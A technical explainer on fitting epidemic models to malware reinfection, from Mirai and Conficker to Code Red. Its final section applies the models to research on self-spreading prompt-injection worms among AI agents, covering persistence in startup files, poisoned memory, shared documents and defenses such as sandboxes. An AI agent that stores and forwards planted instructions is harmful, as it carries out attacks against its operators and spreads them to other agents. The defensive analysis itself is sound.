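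With enough data, a Cox proportional-hazards model can estimate a multiplier for each characteristic's effect on the hazard while adjusting for the others. In Moore's example, the event is the end of an infection that redirects search users to illicit pharmacies. Infections on .edu sites ended at 0.77 times the rate on .com sites, after adjusting for PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance. When the event is infection instead, an analyst can include "previously infected" as a characteristic, and its multiplier is the ratio needed here.

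Matching by device model still fails under very heavy attack. If malware reaches every exposed camera within an hour, most cameras that have never been infected are protected or offline, so the comparison hazard measured from them is too low. Using newly connected decoys of the same model avoids this problem, provided their network settings resemble those of the real devices.

### When the ratio is neither 0 nor 1

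A ratio of 0.2 can mean that cleanup fully protected 80% of hosts, or that every cleaned host now blocks 80% of attacks. Step 2 helps distinguish these cases because, under steady attack, the reinfection hazard falls over time if only some hosts are still vulnerable, but stays constant if all are equally resistant.

Magpantay, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *The reinfection threshold, revisited*, call uniform partial protection "leaky" and write the ratio as ε. Pagliara and Leonard study the same structure and also allow ratios above 1. Without hosts entering or leaving the population, the equations are

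dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI + εβRI − γI

dR/dt = γI − εβRI

Here R contains every clean host that has had the malware before, including hosts with little or no protection. Once all hosts have had it, S is zero and the infection can persist only if ε × R0 is above 1. If it does persist, the endemic level is 1 − 1/(ε × R0). At R0 = 3, a ratio ε of 0.5 gives an endemic level of 33%, while at 0.3 the malware dies out. For leaky protection, the analyst should therefore compare the ratio with 1/R0. *Optimal protection and vaccination against epidemics with reinfection risk* (2025) adds people who choose to protect themselves. In that version, only recovered people without such protection count toward the reinfection rate.

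The reinfection threshold is the point where R0 equals 1/ε. Researchers have disputed whether it is a real threshold when individuals also enter and leave the population, since the infection then persists on both sides of it. Magpantay and colleagues found that the infection's behavior still changes near the threshold when infections are short compared with lifetimes. With ε = 0.25, the threshold is at R0 = 4. The population settles after a series of shrinking waves at R0 = 3, as in SIR with births and deaths, but settles smoothly at R0 = 5, as in SIS. In their simulations, R0 was also harder to estimate above the threshold.

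If infection really leaves hosts more vulnerable, an outbreak can take off even when R0 is below 1. With R0 = 0.8 and ε = 2, a few infected hosts can't start an outbreak among hosts that have never had the malware. But new infections outnumber removals once more than a quarter of hosts have had it, and the endemic level is 38%. Pagliara and Leonard proved that, in such cases, an infection can seem to die out for an arbitrarily long time and then surge back. A ratio of 2 from unmatched hosts is not enough to predict this, because the selection effect described above can produce the same ratio.

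### Step 4: Find bounds for q and ω

Çetin and colleagues argued that any vulnerable device connected directly to the internet would catch Mirai again within 21 days. If so, every customer who remained exposed should have reappeared during the five-month follow-up. Only five of 97 did, so the other 92 (95%) were protected, shielded by a router, or offline.

The laboratory camera with the login lockout is a partial exception. Even if one in seven exposed devices resisted indefinitely, the five reappearances would represent about six exposed customers, and the estimate would fall only to 94%.

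The 35-day tracking rule matters more. About 12 of the 97 customers did not count as clean after 14 days, and counting all 12 as reinfections gives the other bound. If none of them were among the five later cases, removal failed to protect 17 customers, which leaves 80 of 97, or 82%.

| Removals counted as leaving the customer exposed | Share that protected |
|---|---|
| Those of the 5 customers who reappeared during the five months | 95% |
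| Those of these 5 and of the 12 not clean after 14 days | 82% |
| These 17, plus one unseen removal per customer | 41% |

The last row allows for reinfections that happened too quickly to appear in the records. If each customer had one restart followed by reinfection within the hour, there would be 97 more removals that gave no protection, and the share of removals that protected a customer would fall to 80 of 194. More hidden restarts would lower that share further, so 82% is a lower bound on the share of customers protected, but not on the share of removals that gave protection.

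This affects γ as well. Suppose a camera appears to be infected for four days. Mirai may have been removed only once, when the owner changed the password and restarted the camera, which gives γ = 0.25 per day and q = 1. Or the camera may have restarted every day and caught Mirai again within minutes, until the owner changed the password on the fourth day, which gives γ = 1 per day and q = 0.25. Outside records show only the product qγ, the rate of lasting removals, which is 0.25 per day in both cases.

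An analyst who takes γ from restart logs and q from customer counts would therefore overstate protection, by up to a factor of four in this example. Both values have to use the same definition of a removal. If the outbreak threshold matters, the analyst needs the true γ, because R0 depends on it. The device's own record of its last restart can provide the true γ.

Some of this protection came only from disconnecting the device, which 42 of the 97 customers reported doing. Even if all 42 were among the 80 who stayed clean, another 38 customers (39% of the 97) stayed clean without reporting a disconnection. The true share with lasting protection on a connected device could be lower, because some owners evidently switch devices off without telling anyone. When the researchers scanned 349 infected addresses for open ports, 67 were already offline.

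The return rate ω comes from the hazard among hosts that were initially protected. Such a host must first lose its protection and then meet an attack, so the average time to reinfection is

1/h = 1/ω + 1/λ

where λ is the force of infection on an exposed host. If the average wait is 105 days and exposed hosts catch the malware after five days, protection lasts 100 days on average. For Mirai, the wait for an attack is so short that h is almost equal to ω.

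If all five late reappearances came from protection that had lapsed, ω is 0.00035 per day. The confidence interval of 2% to 12% gives an average protection time of 1,200 to 7,400 days. These figures assume that protection keeps lapsing at the same rate for years after the records stop. The data show only that it rarely lapsed within five months, and many of the devices may have been unplugged during that time.

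For phishing sites, q and ω both depend on how one explains the later recompromises. If protection never lapsed, the mixture in Step 2 gives a q of 81%. At the other extreme, if attackers found all the exposed sites within four weeks and every later recompromise came from lapsed protection, q is 93% and ω is 0.006 per week, so protection lasts 3.3 years on average. Both values of q count a site as protected if attackers never looked for it, and both miss sites that attackers retook within a week.

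If q rises sharply when the analyst requires more quiet days before counting a reinfection, the records contain many early reappearances, some of which may be failed removals rather than new infections.

### Step 5: Choose the model by comparing timescales

Three lengths of time matter: how long an infection lasts (1/γ), how long protection lasts (1/ω), and the period the model has to cover.

| Finding | Model |
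|---|---|
| Few removals protect, or protection ends much sooner than an infection would | SIS |
| Nearly all removals protect, for much longer than the period modeled | SIR |
| Many removals protect, but protection lapses during the period | SIRS, with q |
| Some types of host are rarely protected and others nearly always | A mixture with separate groups |
| All cleaned hosts resist some attacks, at a steady rate | Leaky protection, with ε |

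A tenfold difference can count as "much sooner" when choosing SIS. If every removal protects a host for one day and infections last ten days, the denominator in the endemic-level formula is 1.1, so SIS overstates the endemic level by 10%.

For SIR, protection has to last much longer than the modeled period, because a new outbreak can start long before the average host loses its protection. At R0 = 3, an SIR outbreak leaves 94% of hosts protected. The malware can spread again once the susceptible share reaches one third, about 0.34/ω after the outbreak ends. If protection lasts 1,000 days on average, that is 11 months. A three-month SIR forecast would then be reasonable, but a three-year forecast would miss any second wave.

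SIRS and a mixture can have the same average q and still behave differently. In SIRS with q = 0.8, each removal has a one in five chance of leaving the host exposed, regardless of which host it is or whether it has been reinfected before. In a mixture, the same exposed fifth of hosts keeps getting reinfected, and patching them could end most of the reinfections. If hosts with two infections have a much higher hazard after the second cleanup than the average after the first, a mixture fits better.

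For the Mirai customers, the median infection lasted 27 hours and protection usually outlasted the five-month follow-up. A model of the next few months could use SIR as an approximation, or add a q of 0.82 to 0.95 if repeat infections matter. A model with that q should use the apparent removal rate, because the q counts each customer's quick reinfections as one long infection. For exposed devices that people only reboot, as in the laboratory, the same steps lead to SIS.

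These values may not apply to other hosts. The 97 customers had all been through quarantine, and a provider that only emails its customers could have a much lower q. If the values are wrong for a host, counting repeat infections after the model is in use would reveal it.

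## Why infection curves alone rarely decide between the models

Counts of infected hosts over time are easier to obtain than histories of individual hosts, so researchers often fit epidemic models to these counts and prefer the model that fits best. They can rarely tell from the fit whether cleaned hosts can catch the malware again. In almost six years of data on the Conficker worm, SIS and SIR fitted the worldwide infection curve equally well. This happens because an SIS model can reproduce almost any curve if its removal rate may change over time, as a short calculation shows.

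### Six years of Conficker

Conficker began spreading in late 2008 through a flaw in Windows, and later also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Every day, infected PCs tried to contact a list of web domains for instructions. Defenders registered these domains before the attackers could and directed them to their own server, called a sinkhole, which logged each PC that made contact.

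Märtens and colleagues used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the internet addresses that appeared each hour and averaged the counts by week, which gave them 280 figures. Nobody knew how many PCs were vulnerable, so they scaled the curve to make its peak equal 90% of hosts.

Their SIS model has a constant infection rate β and a removal rate that changes over time. With y for the infected share, the equation is

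dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − γ(t)y

The Conficker study uses an SIS model because some countermeasures gave incomplete protection and reinfections were well documented. The removal rate γ varies in the model because the effort to remove the worm changed over the years. When γ is very high, infections are so short that a host is almost immune, so the study describes its model as a blend of SIS and SIR.

The table shows the fits to the worldwide curve for this model and for an ordinary SIR model with constant rates. β is converted to new infections per infected host per year.

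| Model | Fitted parameters | Adjusted R² | Fitted β per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 4 | 0.99 | not reported |
| SIS, simplest removal curve | 4 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| SIS, more flexible removal curve | 5 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| SIS, most flexible removal curve | 6 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, and adjusted R² penalizes extra parameters. The four-parameter SIR model did as well as the five-parameter SIS model, and Märtens and colleagues called SIR the more economical choice at this scale.

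SIS did better on smaller populations. Across 40 countries, it fitted worse than SIR in only three, which the researchers attributed to the fitting procedure. In some countries, infections leveled off at the end of the period, which SIS could reproduce but SIR's steadily falling curve couldn't. The researchers also fitted the models to the 30 networks with the most infected addresses, most of them presumably internet providers. Four networks had data so distorted that no model fitted well. On the rest, SIS had a larger advantage than it had for countries. In the network AS8452, infections rose again after the peak, which SIR with constant rates can't reproduce.

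These results are not clear evidence of reinfection, because the SIS model was also more flexible and could fit noise more easily, as Märtens and colleagues acknowledged. More importantly, only the SIS model allowed the removal rate to change.

### Why SIS can reproduce almost any curve

Take any smooth curve y(t) that stays between 0 and 1, and let y′ be its slope. Rearranging the SIS equation gives the removal rate that the curve requires:

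γ(t) = β(1 − y) − y′/y

Substituting this rate back into the SIS equation cancels the terms containing β and leaves dy/dt = y′. An SIS model that starts at the same infected share therefore follows the curve exactly.

The only restriction is that a removal rate can't be negative. This requires

β ≥ y′ / (y(1 − y))

at every moment. Over a limited period, the right-hand side of a smooth curve has a largest value, and any β above that value works. Each such β comes with its own removal rate, so infinitely many SIS models fit the same curve perfectly.

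One of the curves that SIS can reproduce is the SIR curve itself. In an SIR outbreak with constant rates, y′/y is βS − γ. Substituting this into the formula for the removal rate gives

γ(t) = β(1 − y) − βS + γ = γ + βR

because 1 − y − S is R. In the SIR model, attacks on the removed hosts fail. In the SIS model, the attacks succeed, but faster cleanup cancels their effect on the total.

At the illustrative rates of β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, the SIS model would show the same number of infected hosts as the SIR model every day only if its removal rate rose from 0.1 to 0.38 per day during the outbreak. But the SIR outbreak would include 94 infections per 100 hosts, all of them first infections, while the SIS outbreak would include about 227 per 100 hosts, most of them reinfections. A defender with only the curve couldn't tell which outbreak had happened.

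Märtens and colleagues were surprised that both models fitted their data and wondered whether SIR might be a special case of SIS with changing rates. For the curve of infected hosts, it is, because SIR gives the same curve as SIS with a removal rate of γ + βR. Their fitted removal rate started low, rose steeply and then leveled off, which they interpreted as removal becoming more effective. That interpretation is uncertain because R follows the same S-shaped path in an SIR outbreak, so a constant removal rate combined with lasting protection would produce the same pattern.

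### Giving SIR the same freedom

SIR can also reproduce a flat tail if its removal rate may vary. The required rate is

γ(t) = βS − y′/y

where S falls as hosts become infected. When the curve is flat or falling, y′ is zero or negative, so this rate is never negative. Suppose that 10% of hosts are infected for 30 days in a row and the other 90% are susceptible at the start. With β = 0.3 per day, SIS needs a constant removal rate of 0.27 per day. SIR needs a rate that falls from 0.27 to 0.11, because new infections become rarer as susceptible hosts run out.

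A late rise is harder to reproduce with SIR, because enough susceptible hosts must remain to sustain it. But if the number of vulnerable hosts is unknown, as it was for Conficker, an analyst can assume a number large enough that infections use up only a small share of them, and SIR can then produce the rise too. The comparison on AS8452 therefore shows that SIR with constant rates was wrong for that network, but it does not show that cleaned hosts were reinfected.

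An infection curve can rule out a model whose rates are known to be constant. With constant rates, infections in SIS don't fall after reaching their endemic level, and infections in SIR don't level off above zero. Conficker's worldwide decline therefore rules out constant-rate SIS. But few analysts could defend the assumption that nothing affecting the rates changed over six years.

New hosts can also produce a flat tail. In the SIR model with births and deaths that Magpantay and colleagues analyze, infection persists because new susceptible individuals keep arriving. If owners replaced each host with another vulnerable one after 1,000 days on average, the illustrative rates would give a steady infected share of about 0.7%, even with no reinfection.

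Magpantay and colleagues also define an "effective" susceptible share, which weights partly protected hosts by how easily they catch the infection. In the models discussed here, the curve's growth rate is β times this share, minus the removal rate. A count of infected hosts can show the growth rate, but not whether the susceptible hosts are new, previously infected or a mix of both.

### What the fitted numbers mean

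The fitted parameters for Conficker also depend on the version of the model. Adding a parameter to the removal curve left R² at 0.99 but lowered β from 2.2 to 1.4 per year, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two values don't overlap. Each interval covers uncertainty within one version of the model but not the choice between versions, which mattered more here.

The five-parameter fit even has an impossible removal rate. According to the published parameters, the rate starts at about −1 per year and stays negative for the first 37 weeks, which would mean that cleanup was creating infections. The fitted β was too low to account for the worm's growth in that period. Raising β to about 4 per year and recalculating the removal rate would give exactly the same curve with no negative removal rates.

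Märtens and colleagues warned that different parameter values often produce similar trends, which makes it "nearly impossible to draw security insights with confidence". They also doubted that the infection rate and the network had stayed constant for so long, and expected that adding parameters to relax those assumptions would worsen the problem. Their remedy was to measure the hidden quantities separately.

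Dates can help in interpreting an infection curve if they are right. The data used by Märtens and colleagues begin in February 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that Microsoft had already released the patch for the Windows flaw when Conficker was first detected in November 2008. The patch was therefore available throughout the period, so its release can't explain a later change in the removal rate. Märtens and colleagues date the release to November 2009, which conflicts with their statement that it came four months before their data begin.

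Asghari and colleagues used the same sinkhole data and decided against epidemic models. SIR fitted reasonably well, but it assumes no reinfection, and some companies had struggled with repeated Conficker infections. For some countries, different sets of SIR parameters also fitted equally well. The team needed parameters with a stable meaning to compare cleanup between countries.

A purely descriptive curve, with S-shaped growth up to a peak and then a constant percentage decline, reached an R² between 0.95 and 1 in all 62 countries studied and fitted better than SIR in almost all of them. The curve assumes nothing about how the worm spreads or what happens to a cleaned PC. A high R² is therefore weak evidence even that a model's account of transmission is right.

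The median decline was 0.9% per week, or 37% per year. This is the rate of removals minus the rate of new infections. If there were no new infections, the average infection would have lasted about two years. But if infections lasted only ten weeks on average, 91 new infections for every 100 removals would produce the same decline. The decline could therefore mean that owners rarely cleaned their PCs, or that they cleaned them often while the worm kept spreading.

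### Fits to other outbreaks

Kephart and White compared their theory with virus incidents among business PCs in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993). Viruses spread more slowly than exponentially and infected surprisingly few machines. Kephart and White attributed the slow spread to people exchanging software mostly locally. To explain the low numbers, they proposed a "kill signal", in which people who find an infected machine also have its neighbors checked.

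Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires cleaned machines to become immune. But protection after cleanup would also reduce the number of infected machines, so a low number alone isn't enough to distinguish protection from a kill signal.

*Modeling computer virus prevalence with a susceptible-infected-susceptible model with reintroduction* (Wierman and Marchette, 2004) extends SIS so that a virus can return from outside the population after dying out. In a simple version of this model, suppose each susceptible host has a 0.1% chance per day of catching the virus from outside, with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 per day. R0 is only 0.5, too low for the virus to persist by itself, but outside infections hold it at about 1.9% of hosts. Plain SIS with an R0 of 1.02 has a flat tail at the same level. A defender would need to know which model is right, because blocking outside infections would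 end the outbreak only in the first case.

The Code Red worm of July 2001 attacked Microsoft web servers and stopped spreading at midnight UTC on July 19, as its code instructed. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) explained the outbreak with two factors missing from earlier models. People patched or disconnected servers before the worm reached them, and the worm's own traffic overloaded routers, which slowed its spread. With Q for the share of hosts protected before infection, and all groups written as shares, their equations are

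dS/dt = −β(t)SI − μS(I + R)

dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μS(I + R)

β(t) = β₀(1 − I)^η

The term μS(I + R) speeds up patching as more hosts are infected and more people hear about the worm. The last equation lowers the infection rate as infected hosts fill the network with traffic, and the exponent η controls the strength of this effect.

Zou and colleagues chose β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3 to match the data. With these values, their two-factor model reproduced a decline in the Code Red worm's activity during its last hours that a simpler model had missed. The simpler model implied that Code Red had infected nearly all vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas the two-factor model put the share at about 60%.

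The two-factor model has no reinfection. Zou and colleagues rejected SIS because they thought a patched or cleaned computer was likely to be immune, but they also wrote that rebooting an infected server made it susceptible again. One of their datasets recorded only the first time each internet address attacked, so a server that caught the worm again under the same address wouldn't have been counted twice. A good fit to that dataset therefore couldn't have tested their assumption about immunity.

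Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues (2016), in *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*, had to change their model because the data didn't record reboots. They put servers that had stopped attacking into an "inactive" group from which they couldn't return. Their first fit to the July outbreak had an error of about 10%. They reduced this to 0.2% by starting with three infected servers instead of 4,181 and lowering the number of vulnerable servers from 6 million to 2 million (Zou and colleagues had assumed 1 million). They said they didn't know whether their parameters were correct, and their fit covered only the rising part of the outbreak, when SIS and SIR differ least.

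The same limitation affects a much larger dataset. In *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019) fitted SIR-type models to a year of reports from Microsoft's antivirus software. The models allowed malware to spread either between machines or from a central source, such as an infected website. Predicted and actual numbers of infected machines had a rank correlation of 0.84. But the data for each malware file were daily counts of the machines on which it appeared for the first time, so a file's return to a machine after cleanup didn't change the count. The models may have predicted the reach of malware well, but these data can't support SIR over SIS.

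### Evidence that separates the models

Histories of individual hosts, like those in the reinfection studies described earlier, are the most direct evidence. If they aren't available, an analyst can watch what happens when cleanup slows or stops.

Suppose that β is 0.3 per day and defenders raise the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.4 per day until the malware has almost gone, then return it to 0.1. Under SIS, the infected share starts growing again at about 0.2 per day. Under SIR, an outbreak that runs its course at the original rates leaves only 6% of hosts susceptible. Even if defenders then halved the removal rate to 0.05, each new infection would cause only 0.36 others, and the malware couldn't come back. But if fast cleanup ends an SIR outbreak early, many hosts have never been infected, so infections can rebound under either model. The analyst therefore needs to know which hosts are infected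 in the second wave.

Code Red provided a natural test of the two models because it was programmed to spread again from August 1. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports more than 359,000 infected addresses on July 19 and about 275,000 by midnight on August 1, and attributes the difference to patching. The totals alone don't show whether every server infected in July had become immune. The August infections could all have been on servers the worm had missed, since Zou and colleagues estimated that about 40% of vulnerable servers were still uninfected five hours before the July outbreak stopped.

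A survey of once-infected servers distinguishes the models more clearly. Every day from July 24 to August 28, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the addresses infected in July at random and checked whether the server there still had the flaw. When the worm returned on August 1, almost two weeks after the first outbreak, only about 32% of the servers that responded had the patch. The other 68% could catch it again, so SIR was wrong for most of these servers. The patched share rose to 64% only after the second outbreak had begun.

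This survey comes closer to measuring the immunizing share q than any of the fitted curves do, but it does not measure q exactly. Rebooting removed Code Red from memory, and owners could install the patch days later, so some servers went from infected to susceptible and only then to protected. A model would represent this as a low q combined with later patching of susceptible hosts. Repeating the survey every day made the delay visible.

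Patching also varied widely between countries. On August 14, 66% of the servers in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 60% in the United States, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. A model with a single worldwide q would have overstated protection in some countries and understated it in others.

Surveys have limits too. Some servers didn't respond, perhaps because their owners had disconnected them or a provider was blocking the traffic. Nearly every attempt to reach servers at AOL failed. Many providers also reassign addresses, so the machine at an address might not have been the one infected in July.

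Reassigned addresses can make one model look like the other. Between August 2 and 16, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. If an infected PC gets a new address every day, each old address seems to recover and stay clean, as in SIR. If a provider later gives one of those addresses to another infected PC, the records show a reinfection, as in SIS, even though neither PC's condition has changed. Host histories and surveys therefore need an identifier that stays with the machine, such as a provider's customer record or a device serial number.

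## AI agents infected through messages and stored instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, to carry out tasks for its user. Text alone can infect an agent. If it follows harmful instructions in a message, saves them and repeats them to other agents, the instructions spread much like a worm, without any change to the model itself. Deleting the saved text leaves the agent as vulnerable as before, so SIS is the natural starting point. Some defenses protect cleaned agents from reinfection, and projections of an outbreak depend heavily on how many operators use them. None of the studies below followed individual agents to measure how often the same instructions reinfected them after cleanup.

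### How AgentWorm survives a restart

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent, with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. At the start of every session, an OpenClaw agent reads text files that describe its role and rules, and it can edit those files. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits these files. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to get harmful instructions into a clean agent's startup file. The trial succeeded only if the clean agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful task after a restart and later passed the instructions on.

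The researchers tested five language models, three harmful tasks and three ways of delivering the instructions: a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace and a direct message. They ran each combination 50 times, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%. Newer versions of at least four of the five models have come out since, so the individual rates may be out of date.

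In another 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the instructions were still in the startup file after every restart. A restart clears Mirai from a camera, but it didn't clear the infection from these agents, so the removal rate γ was zero unless somebody intervened. These trials used the paper's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was also the easiest to infect.

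In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of persistence with a different attack. They wiped each agent's context (the text the model is currently working from) after every session, but the instructions survived in the agent's files. Agents that had saved the instructions in their startup file infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved them elsewhere, which often overlooked them in the next session.

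### What counts as removal

The table applies the earlier classification of cleanup methods to agents.

| Action | Infection gone? | Protection afterward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the session | Only if no file contains the instructions | None | I → S, or stays I |
| Clearing memory | If no copy remains in other files | None, and it can erase saved warnings | I → S, or stays I; R → S |
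| Restoring the configuration | If the backup is clean and no other copy remains | None, unless the backup includes a defense | I → S, I → R or stays I |
| Isolating the agent | No | It can't spread the infection while isolated | I → R, then back to I |
| Running its tools in a sandbox | Not by itself | Yes, against changes to its startup files | S → R; I → R if the operator also restores the files |
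| Changing the model | Only if the new model rejects the stored text | Depends on the new model | I → S, I → R or stays I |

Agents that clean their own memory often leave harmful content behind or lose useful memories. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, planted harmful content in agents' long-term memory and later asked the agents to clean it up. Averaged over 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the agents removed the harmful content in 86% of poisoned cases. Only 56% of cleanups both removed it and kept all the useful memories that the test required, and this figure ranged from 21% to 93% between combinations.

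An operator can avoid a partial cleanup by wiping an assistant's memory completely, but infected files may still be in circulation. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which assistants never talk to each other and only read and write documents that their users share. In the larger simulations, which had 30 assistants each, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. The researchers argue that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak because the next infected document can infect it again. They didn't reset any assistants to test this, but 69% to 100% of clean assistants that read an infected document adopted its instructions, depending on the model.

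The basic SIS model leaves out these documents, which act like the outside source of infection in the earlier model of viruses that return after dying out. Suppose an assistant reads ten shared documents a week, 5% of them carry the instructions, and 69% of exposures cause infection. After cleanup, the assistant would be reinfected in about three weeks on average, even if no other assistant was infected.

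Changing the model can end an infection without anyone editing the files. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed harmful instructions in the startup file of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent refused to follow them, deleted them and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model resists. A longer search may also find an attack that works on a resistant model. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 development runs before it spread reliably between assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost and warned against treating that failure as immunity.

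*INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a defense that replaces the agents behind an attack with benign ones and edits the replies of the agents they infected. Replacement removes the infected host, while editing relies on harmless messages gradually outweighing the harmful ones.

### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each cycle of interaction, every infected agent contacts k others, and the attack succeeds with probability a. Defenders clean a share c of infected agents per cycle, and the cleaned agents become susceptible again. The researchers converted these numbers to continuous rates:

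β = ln(1 + k × a)

γ = −ln(1 − c)

The share of infected agents cleaned per cycle, called c here, is γ in the original notation. With five contacts per cycle, the projected endemic level is 95–97% if defenders clean 5% of infected agents per cycle and 37–58% if they clean half. The ranges reflect differences between models.

The 37% figure is for Kimi-K2.5, with a success rate of 40%. The infection rate β is ln 3, or 1.099 per cycle, and γ is 0.693, so R0 is 1.585. The SIS endemic level is then 1 − 1/1.585, or 37%.

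The result changes greatly if cleanup protects agents. The next table uses the general model from earlier with the same β and γ, and varies only the immunizing share q and the return rate ω.

| What happens to cleaned agents | Peak infected | Infected in the long run | Cleanups per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become susceptible (SIS) | 37% | 37% | 26 every cycle |
| Half gain protection, for 50 cycles on average (q = 0.5, ω = 0.02) | 13% | 2% | 1.4 every cycle |
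| All gain permanent protection (SIR) | 8% | 0% | 63 in total |

In SIS, defenders would have to clean about 10,000 of the 40,000 agents every cycle, indefinitely. In SIR, about 25,000 agents would each catch the infection once, and then the outbreak would end. The middle row's values are only illustrative, but they show how much the projection depends on an assumption that the AgentWorm trials didn't test.

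### Whether faster cleanup can stop the spread

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise". That is true of the cleanup rates they tried with two or more contacts per cycle, but their own equations give a rate that would work. The infection dies out when γ is larger than β, which requires

c > ka / (1 + ka)

For Kimi-K2.5, ka is 2, so each infected agent infects two others per cycle. Cleaning two of the resulting three leaves one, so defenders have to clean more than two-thirds of infected agents per cycle to shrink the outbreak. For MiniMax-M2.5, the threshold is 81%. The paper's graph includes a case where cleaning half is enough. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, the threshold is 39%, and the projected outbreak dies out.

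The two-thirds threshold assumes that cleanup also reaches agents infected during the same cycle. If defenders find only older infections, cleaning the original agent still leaves its two new victims infected. The number of infected agents then at least doubles every cycle early in the outbreak, whatever share of older infections defenders clean. To stop this growth, they would have to clean agents more than once per cycle. A cycle lasts only as long as one round of contacts, so manual cleanup would probably be far too slow for agents that exchange messages every few minutes. The researchers' practical warning is therefore reasonable, although the general claim is wrong.

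The projection's inputs are also uncertain. The researchers chose 5% to represent occasional manual oversight and 50% to represent a very active response. They didn't measure how quickly operators clean infected agents, and they didn't expose cleaned agents to the attack again.

The 40% success rate probably understates how easily the instructions spread between Kimi-K2.5 agents, because it excludes agents that passed them on without carrying out the harmful task. Agents passed the instructions on in 55% of trials. Using that figure instead raises the SIS endemic level from 37% to 48% and the cleanup threshold from 67% to 73%.

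Other simplifications make the projection too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a suspicious request. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

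Infection curves may not be enough to estimate the missing rates. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted SIS and SIR to the spread of alarm among simulated agents during an evacuation. In fits to individual runs, SIS gave a fairly stable ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate but couldn't determine either rate well. Neither model reproduced both phases of the curve with a single pair of rates.

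### Defenses that protect cleaned agents

OpenClaw includes a setting that blocks AgentWorm by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a container whose file changes disappear when the session ends. The worm's instructions therefore never reach the real startup file. With this setting on, the attack failed in all 180 trials across four models.

The sandbox resembles a patch because it prevents new infections but doesn't delete instructions already in the startup file. An operator who restores a clean file moves the agent from I to R if they also turn on the sandbox, and to S if they don't. If every removal involves restoring the file, q is the share of removals in which the operator also turns on the sandbox.

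That share may be close to zero by default. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, including backups and active deployments, and none had the sandbox turned on. But operators who publish their settings may not be typical, and those who have just dealt with an infection have more reason to change their settings.

The protection ends when somebody turns the sandbox off, and this contributes to ω. No one has measured how often that happens, but one OpenClaw operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then chose a weaker setting.

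Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped all the harmful tasks in the AgentWorm trials, reducing the overall success rate to zero, but it did little to stop the worm's instructions from spreading. With the restriction, 75% of agents still saved the instructions, compared with 79% without it, and 70% passed them on, compared with 76%. The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". They belong in I, and an analyst who counted them as protected would wrongly predict that the outbreak was ending.

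*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes other ways to interrupt the storage step, including sealing important configuration files and restricting what an agent can promote to long-term memory. If these defenses work, they would also protect cleaned agents for as long as the defenses stay in place.

The evidence on written warnings is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' startup files and found near-total immunity, even against attacks they had developed to overcome it. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of security rules from the OpenClaw community, and the strictest lowered the attacks' success rate only from 65% to 37%. The attacks and models differed between the studies, so immunity in one setting may not carry over to another.

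A warning that stops only some attacks gives leaky protection. With five contacts per cycle and half of infected agents cleaned, an attack success rate of 65% gives an endemic level of 52%. If every agent had the strictest rules and the success rate fell to 37%, the endemic level would still be 34%. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. Without security rules, the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three.

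Restoring an old backup can erase a warning that protects an agent from reinfection. In one *Mind Viruses* trial, a warned agent persuaded an infected one to replace the harmful instructions in its startup file with a note about the attack. If an operator later restored the file from before the infection, the note would disappear and the agent would become susceptible again.

### Infections that last only as long as a session

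Harmful instructions can also affect an agent without reaching its stored files. In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent published *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, an epidemic model of this process that treats each session as a host. A session can be susceptible, exposed to an unsafe plan, infected (it acts on the plan and can pass it on) or recovered. Recovery includes correcting the behavior, isolating the session and resetting it. Recovery gives no permanent immunity, and a reset session can become susceptible again.

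This structure is closest to SIRS. If an agent rejects an unsafe plan and the reason stays in its context, it may resist the same plan later in the session. Starting a new session erases that context, so ending sessions more often shortens infections but also removes protection, as restarting routers did in the KV-botnet case.

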